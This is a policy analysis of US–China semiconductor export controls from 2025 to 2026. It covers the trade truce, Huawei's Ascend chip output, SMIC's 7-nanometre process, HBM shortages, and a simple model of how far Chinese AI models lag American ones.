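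Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and new controls on software. Neither country carried out its threats. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce.

Washington suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade. Beijing suspended its October rules and promised to buy soybeans. It also suspended, until 27 November 2026, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's April licensing rules for rare earths stayed in force, though the White House said China would issue broader licences.

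### Two more months

The truce did not prevent new disputes. In August 2026, Beijing tightened export controls on drones and their parts, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on its countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) described these measures as a response to a series of restrictions on Chinese companies.

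Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, but their governments extended the truce by only two months. Bessent said China had met its soybean commitment but was behind on other farm purchases, and American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were too low, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

Both governments renewed the first suspensions when they were due to end in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China renewed its suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies for the same two months (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

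A week later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said it went against the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The ministry had responded more mildly in June to an earlier American move against chip loopholes, urging Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" without threatening countermeasures (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

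The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of some controls on exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) did not name the goods, though the dates match the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. By the time of the extension, Beijing appears not to have carried out its threat. It may have valued the truce more than a quick response, or decided to wait for the January deadlines.

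### Security controls as bargaining chips

The affiliates rule gave Washington something to offer in October 2025. China suspended its new rules within weeks, along with the older gallium ban, which the affiliates rule had not caused. The new rules were too detailed for officials to have drafted in the nine days after the affiliates rule, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and might have issued them anyway. If so, American negotiators were better off with a new control to trade.

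But much of their gain was the removal of a threat that their own rule had triggered, or at least brought forward. In exchange, they reopened a gap that BIS had considered serious enough to close. For more than a year, unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies have been able to buy American goods that the rule would have restricted, and because the end date is published, they know how long they have to stock up.

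The greater damage is to American credibility. American officials have always denied that the controls are about trade. That is harder to believe after they exchanged software licences for magnets and suspended a security rule as part of a deal that included soybeans. The Dutch and Japanese governments have the most reason to care, because the United States wants them to restrict their own companies' sales on security grounds and risk Chinese retaliation. They could reasonably ask whether the United States will keep the same policy when it negotiates its next trade deal. The Chinese government has also learned that restricting mineral exports can win concessions on chips.

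The remote-access rule shows that the damage has limits. Washington imposed this major control three days before a summit, without offering to withdraw it, and the truce survived. Yet the Treasury helped direct the writing of the rule, and its secretary, Bessent, also negotiates with China on trade, so Chinese officials have reason to think the rule may be negotiable too.

China's mineral controls and American chip controls share a weakness, because both encourage the other country to find new suppliers. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new mines and refineries take years to build. Until they open, American negotiators will have to weigh each new chip control against the risk to the supply of magnets.

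## 2019 to 2026: China's own AI chips

Critics of the controls have argued since 2022 that cutting China off from American AI chips would speed up the growth of a Chinese industry to replace them. That claim could fail if China would have tried just as hard anyway, if the extra effort did not produce more chips, or if the additional chips still fell far short of the American ones China could not buy. The evidence of extra effort is strong, but until 2025 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relied heavily on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

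### What China planned before the controls

In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion at the time), mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies, and bought stakes in Chinese chip firms. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of the country's core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Chipmakers fell far short of those targets. IC Insights, a market research firm, calculated that Chinese-owned factories in China supplied less than 7% of the country's chip market by value in 2021.

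Beijing therefore did not get the idea of self-sufficiency from Washington. But the fund paid for factories without giving Chinese companies a reason to use them. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020, and the only one to use its first EUV process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Huawei had little reason to switch to a Chinese manufacturer, let alone build its own plants.

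### Money, orders and equipment

The Chinese government raised a second Big Fund of about 204 billion yuan in October 2019 and a third of 344 billion in May 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third fund put $2 billion into ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of DRAM. These sums are weak evidence about the effect of US controls, because officials were already planning the second fund in early 2018, before the ban on ZTE.

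In 2019 the Communist Party's Central Office also ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei was preparing to meet this demand with a 7-nanometre AI chip that TSMC would make in 2020. American rules that year cut Huawei off from TSMC, which at first set back China's AI chips and benefited Nvidia.

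The clearest change was that Chinese chipmakers bought more Chinese equipment. Chipmakers are cautious customers because one unreliable machine can ruin wafers that have already gone through hundreds of steps. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to get their machines onto production lines, and without that experience they could not improve them. Once American machines became hard to get, chipmakers had to try local ones. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, increased its revenue from 3.3 billion yuan in 2018 to 29.8 billion in 2024, with about half of that growth coming after 2022. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for any new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

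Huawei changed the most. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Huawei probably wouldn't have done this if it could still order from TSMC. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

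### How SMIC prints 7-nanometre chips without EUV

According to CSIS, SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 rule. The Dutch government had withheld EUV machines, so SMIC used immersion machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. In a single exposure, an immersion machine can print parallel lines no closer together than about 76 nanometres. SMIC's latest process, N+3, needs some lines only 32 nanometres apart.

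Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC does this by slicing up a Huawei phone chip and measuring it under an electron microscope. The method is called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film, then etch it away everywhere except on the two sides of each line. Removing the original lines leaves twice as many, 64 nanometres apart.
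3. A second round of coating and etching doubles the number again, so the lines are 32 nanometres apart.
4. The factory etches this pattern into the silicon, and uses further exposures to remove lines where the design has none.

Each round takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect. If the film is slightly too thick, every line that depends on it ends up in the wrong place. The method also needs more etching, deposition and inspection machines, which American companies are strong in. CSIS's industry sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had plenty of lithography machines but was short of these other tools.

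James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both already used repeated patterning to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so withholding EUV was never enough to stop SMIC from doing the same. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV for several layers. But that is half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest generation, Rubin.

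### From a phone chip to an AI chip

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. American rules had limited Huawei's recent phones to 4G, but this one had a 5G processor. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, confirmed that SMIC had made the chip on its second-generation 7-nanometre process. Chinese media celebrated, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

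But AI chips are much harder to make than phone chips because they are bigger. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of the dies work. The table applies the same defect rate to the dies in two of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
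|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 | about 460 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | about 140 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | about 80 | 18% | about 14 |

A 910C needs two dies, so one wafer makes 320 phone chips or seven AI chips. The calculated 18% is close to the 20% yield that CSIS's sources gave for SMIC's Ascend dies. The *Financial Times* reported about 40%, which CSIS thinks may include dies that only partly work. When TSMC began making Nvidia's large chips at 7 nanometres in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies were perfect. The table may also explain why Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies, even though that left less room for arithmetic circuits.

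### The dies that came from TSMC

Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC's yields at first. Epoch estimates that it obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside an Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

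Unnamed officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei in this way. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs. Those chips would have needed roughly two million dies, or about 2.6 million if a quarter of the chips failed during packaging, as CSIS's sources reported for the 910C. If the higher figure for TSMC is right, its dies alone would have been enough for nearly everything Huawei shipped in those two years. SMIC was also producing dies, but Huawei's early growth is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do on their own.

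SMIC caught up partly by getting American machines from other Chinese companies. Two of them, SiEn and Pensun, had told suppliers they would make only older kinds of chips, according to CSIS's sources. They then sold unused machines to SMIC, which also received some from a Huawei plant in Dongguan. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below in 2026. At a 20% yield, a third of that capacity would supply about 1.4 million 910Cs a year after packaging losses.

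SMIC may soon have more customers for those lines. Other Chinese designers had continued to use TSMC, which left SMIC with more capacity for Huawei. But the November 2026 rule stops foundries from relying on a customer's description of a chip, and TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). If the pause lasts, designers of phone and car chips could compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

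### Running out of foreign memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the main limit on Huawei's output. China had stockpiled 13 million stacks by the time the American controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million, including seven million in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. CSIS compared giving so much warning to "attacking without the surprise". A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

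Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory available from each source. Its central figure is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

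The total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship, but the two figures are not fully independent because the 950PR number comes from a report of Huawei's own plans. The smuggling estimates are much less certain. Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls them highly speculative.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which only processes prompts. That task depends mainly on arithmetic. A second chip, the 950DT, has faster memory for writing answers. The HBM controls therefore limited the number of chips less than expected, but half of Huawei's new chips have half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

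Only about one in six of the 1.5 million chips uses Chinese HBM. To make HBM, a manufacturer thins DRAM dies, makes thousands of tiny connections through them and stacks them. If each of eight layers had a 95% chance of success, only two-thirds of the stacks would work. CXMT is only a couple of years behind its foreign rivals in ordinary DRAM, but has just begun producing HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expected it to process 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of equipment, and as of September 2025 could still buy some key machines from Japan.

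Even this rapid growth would leave Huawei far behind. Epoch forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the compute that Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte of HBM will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total compute of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. These ratios exclude foreign HBM and the 950PR, so they overstate Nvidia's lead.

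### How the Ascend compares with Nvidia's chips

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128GB | 3.2TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 128GB | 1.6TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 144GB | 4.0TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80GB | 3.35TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | 288GB | 8.0TB/s |

The 950 scores lower than the older 910C because the 910C is faster at 16-bit arithmetic. But the 950 can also work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the newest models increasingly use. At 4 bits, it does 2,000 trillion operations a second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. Since Nvidia will also make about four times as many chips in 2026, Huawei's total output equals that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

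Huawei looks better once price is taken into account. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, a buyer who mainly needs to generate answers gets the same memory bandwidth per dollar from either chip.

Huawei also connects more chips than Nvidia does. Nvidia links 72 in one rack so that any of them can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192, in which distant chips have to share connections. This can work well if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well it does.

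In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster roadmap, with a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations of its Ascend chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030. SMIC cannot shrink its transistors much further, so Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on top of another. Much of the equipment for this is free of export controls. But stacking will not reach the Ascend line until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

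### Counting the chips at Horinger

Estimates of production do not show whether the chips are in use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest AI data centres in China. They measured the cooling equipment and worked out how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for a combined 286 megawatts. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of them were running.

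The satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used Epoch's sales figures to estimate what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

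### DeepSeek moves traffic to Huawei

A weaker chip can still be good enough for some work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, and said the chips were already serving large numbers of users. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reported that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds and each then appeared at 138 tokens a second.

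Those are good speeds, but the chips had less to process than the prompt length suggests. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) adds that DeepSeek reused earlier calculations for 97.2% of the input, which left about 2,800 new tokens to process in a typical prompt. DeepSeek also reported revenue of 118 yuan (about $17) an hour for each chip at off-peak prices. At that rate, revenue would match the purchase price of a $20,000 chip after about seven weeks of constant use, before electricity and other costs.

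This is the best evidence yet that Chinese chips can run a popular AI service, but it is much weaker evidence that they can replace Nvidia's in training. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's software still supports both companies' chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). DeepSeek has not disclosed how much of its traffic runs on each.

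The release may help Huawei more than the traffic does. Programmers have found Huawei's software, CANN, much harder to use than Nvidia's CUDA. Every large service that runs on Ascends exposes faults for Huawei to fix and gives other developers working code to copy. Nvidia built up CUDA in much the same way, with help from its customers, and those in China now have a reason to help Huawei.

### Would China have made more chips without the controls?

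The effect of the controls on China's AI chip output depends on which chips one counts. Chinese plants probably make more AI processors today than they would have without the controls. If Huawei could still use TSMC, SMIC would probably have few customers for 7-nanometre AI processors, and Huawei would have had little reason to pay for new factories. This is uncertain, because without the controls SMIC would also have had EUV machines. CSIS's sources say ASML was ready to ship them to China in early 2020.

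The answer changes if we count every AI chip that Chinese companies design, wherever it is made. Huawei was a strong designer with access to TSMC, the world's best foundry, and a government eager to buy its products. Patel and colleagues calculated that, even without TSMC, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM to match SMIC's capacity. That is over three times Epoch's estimate of its actual output. Huawei might have struggled to sell so many against Nvidia, but Beijing could have reserved government orders for Huawei, as it was already doing in 2019.

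Supporters of the controls can also point out that Huawei's progress has so far depended on TSMC's dies, Samsung's memory and American machines. Chinese companies bought many of these before a deadline or by deceiving the seller. Epoch expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, so output in 2027 will be a better test of what China can make for itself.

The critics' best argument is about the years after that, when a Chinese toolmaker that has spent five years fixing faults on SMIC's production lines will still know how, even if Washington relaxes the rules. If CXMT and the toolmakers succeed, the United States will have lost both its sales and its leverage. Epoch's figures don't rule this out, but they suggest it will take a long time. Even if China makes much more HBM by 2030 than analysts expect, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, at most a fifth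 of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### How much of the shortfall Huawei has filled

Companies headquartered in China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the two financial years before the H20 ban, counting orders billed in other countries. Orders billed to China itself made up about 13% in the second of those years. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, and 13% would be about 3 million. Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000, and Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the compute that Chinese designers produce, so the national total is about 1.1 million. On this rough comparison, Chinese chips replace between a quarter and slightly more than a third of what Chinese companies might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia cannot meet all its orders, so Chinese buyers might have received a smaller share of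 its output, but Chinese chips would fully replace that share only if it were less than a twentieth.

Chinese policy accounts for part of the remaining shortfall. The 600,000 H200s that Chinese regulators have kept in Hong Kong together have about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing could add them to China's supply at any time, but they would then compete with Huawei's chips.

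## 2022 to 2026: has scarce compute slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese AI companies have much less compute than American ones, and China's own chips make up only part of the difference. Yet in early December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was only about three months behind the best commercially available American models. Critics of the export controls see that short lag as a sign that the controls have failed. Supporters reply that Chinese developers might have caught up by now if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

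The two views predict different things:

| Measure | If scarce compute has slowed Chinese AI | If it has made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Chinese models trail by a long or growing interval | They trail by a short or shrinking one |
| Large training runs | American companies carry out nearly all the largest | Chinese companies carry out a similar number |
| Service capacity | Chinese developers struggle to serve their users, or depend on data centres abroad | They can serve everyone who wants their models |
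| Prices | AI chips cost much more in China than elsewhere | They cost about the same |

The evidence on model quality mostly fits the view that scarce compute has made little difference to Chinese AI, but training runs, capacity and prices mostly point to a slowdown.

### Three months or seven?

Most studies compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. This roughly compares China with the United States, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and American companies make the best closed ones.

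*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index. It matches each open-weight model with the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

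Two other studies tested hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

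| What the test covers | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 2026 |
| General ability | Epoch AI | 4 months on average in early 2026 |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, from photographs | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
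| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the short estimates make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, and can focus on the skills that well-known benchmarks reward, but they can't do this with questions they have never seen.

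The tests also show different trends. The lag AISI measured on hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025. It then narrowed, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) judged that it had since stayed roughly the same. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, but on Raschka's index R1 was 130 days behind, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release.

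A lag measured in months also shrinks when the leaders speed up, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponded to a gap of eight points on its capability index. The leaders have gained an average of 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months.

### Who has the compute?

Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI can trace many of them through customs records. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18% of the chips by number. If they supply only 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China is about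 half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

Customs records count chips by where they arrive, so a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and puts the ratio at about six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang estimates it at about seven to one.

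The largest known training runs are also American. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the most compute of any model with an estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the top seven. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest, so the ranking could be missing a large Chinese run.

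Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said so in 2024. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. David Feith writes in a paper from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Tencent's leaders have also called access to chips a major constraint.

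The price of H200 servers in mainland China roughly tripled in a year. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than executives' statements, since executives may blame a shortage to excuse a weak product or to win government support. However, Beijing's own limits on imports account for part of the increase.

Chinese models are cheap to use by comparison. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one. Any company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware, so the lower cost doesn't show that Chinese developers have plenty of chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that America's advantage in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a way to spread. A developer that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres can publish its weights and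 let others run the model.

### A simple model of the lag

How far behind should a country with less compute be? Suppose that the compute behind the best American model grows *g*-fold every year, that a Chinese developer always has one *k*th as much, and that a model's quality depends only on the compute that went into training it. The Chinese developer reaches today's American level once its own compute has grown *k*-fold. If that takes *L* years, then *g* to the power *L* equals *k*, so:

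**L = ln k ÷ ln g**

The largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's site at Horinger, so *k* is about 14. If *g* is 4.5, the lag is 2.64 ÷ 1.50, or about 1.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts growth at fivefold a year, which shortens the lag to 1.6 years, or about 20 months. Epoch's 90% range for *g* is four to six, which gives a lag of 18 to 23 months.

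In this model, if Chinese developers always have a fourteenth as much compute, they always trail by 20 months, and the lag grows only if the deficit grows. Scarce compute could therefore have slowed them even if the lag has held steady for years.

The length of the lag is a bigger problem for the model. If compute grows fivefold a year, a three-month lag requires a compute deficit of only 1.5 times, and a seven-month lag requires 2.6 times. DeepSeek-V3 shows the same mismatch. GPT-6 Astra used about 285 times as much compute as V3 and came out 21 months later. Fivefold annual growth would explain a factor of about 17, so V3 had roughly a seventeenth of the compute that the American trend implies for its release date. Under the model, a deficit that large should mean a lag of 21 months, but in a SemiAnalysis comparison V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was only seven months older.

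### Why the gap is shorter than the model predicts

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the deficit. A country's biggest data centre is only part of its compute, and a developer can spread its work over several sites. National totals are a poor guide too, because most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the labs that build the most advanced models. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. With *k* at 3.5, the model predicts a lag of nine months.

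China also needs only enough chips for a few large training runs. Training GPT-6 Astra would take about 300,000 H100s three months at 40% of full speed. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000, so it would need about 11 months. But 300,000 is only about 11% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can reach this kind of "critical mass" despite a large overall disadvantage. It predicts that this will get harder by 2030, when a single run could need millions of chips.

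Chinese companies built up that supply with chips they stockpiled, smuggled or rented. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips could repeat all of V3's training in three or four days. The total compute that Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely.

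The model's other weak assumption is that only compute matters. Developers also find methods that get the same quality from less compute, and many of these methods spread quickly through published papers and code, or when engineers change jobs. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result *a*-fold every year, and that both countries learn of them at once. Chinese developers then gain from better methods as well as from more chips, and the formula becomes:

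**L = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln a)**

Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given result halves about every eight months, so *a* is slightly under three. The table uses *a* = 3 and *g* = 5.

| What the deficit compares | k | Lag if only compute matters | Lag if both countries share methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest AI data centre in each country | 14 | 20 months | 12 months |
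| All the AI compute in each country | 9 | 16 months | 10 months |
| A leading lab in each country | 3.5 | 9 months | 6 months |

The model's lag of six months is within the measured range, so China could have a real shortage of compute and still be only a short way behind. This match only weakly supports the model, because Parrack's figure of 3.5 is a rough estimate and American labs keep some of their best methods secret. If each improvement took six months to reach China, the lag between labs would be about eight months instead of six.

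Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of the other company's expensive training for the price of using the service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, wants the US government to disrupt the practice and tighten the chip controls.

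Distillation would help explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind without overtaking. A developer can't copy a model before its owner lets people use it, and copying alone is unlikely to produce a better model. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

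Scarce compute doesn't explain the whole lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders on Raschka's index, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yet Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and no export rule keeps it from getting more.

### What the tests leave out

Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies finish their models three months before releasing them and Moonshot releases its own at once, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. If developers in both countries wait equally long, the public lag is about right, but nobody outside the companies knows how much their delays differ.

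Chinese companies may also start keeping their best work private. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. Comparisons of open-weight models would then make China look further behind than it is.

Benchmarks measure how good a country's best model is, not how much work the country can do with it. Parrack argues that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China across its economy and armed forces. This may be the main way scarce compute hurts China. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for free, but each copy needs chips to write code or plan deliveries.

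Compute also affects how fast a lab can improve its models, because researchers need it to test ideas. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. As AI does more of the research, having fewer chips becomes more like having fewer researchers.

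Officials justified the controls mainly by pointing to military AI, where the public evidence is thinnest. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, studies the Chinese military's purchasing documents and describes them as the military's "AI wish list". The Carnegie Endowment counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Both are good evidence that the Chinese state wants American compute, but they don't show how well China's military AI works or whether the controls have delayed it. Many military uses need only small models, so a lag of several months in China's best chatbots is weak evidence of a lag in its military AI.

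### China without the controls

The 2022 rule covered every company in China at once, so researchers have no unaffected Chinese developers to compare with the rest. Comparing China before and after the rule doesn't work either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later and demand for AI chips soared everywhere.

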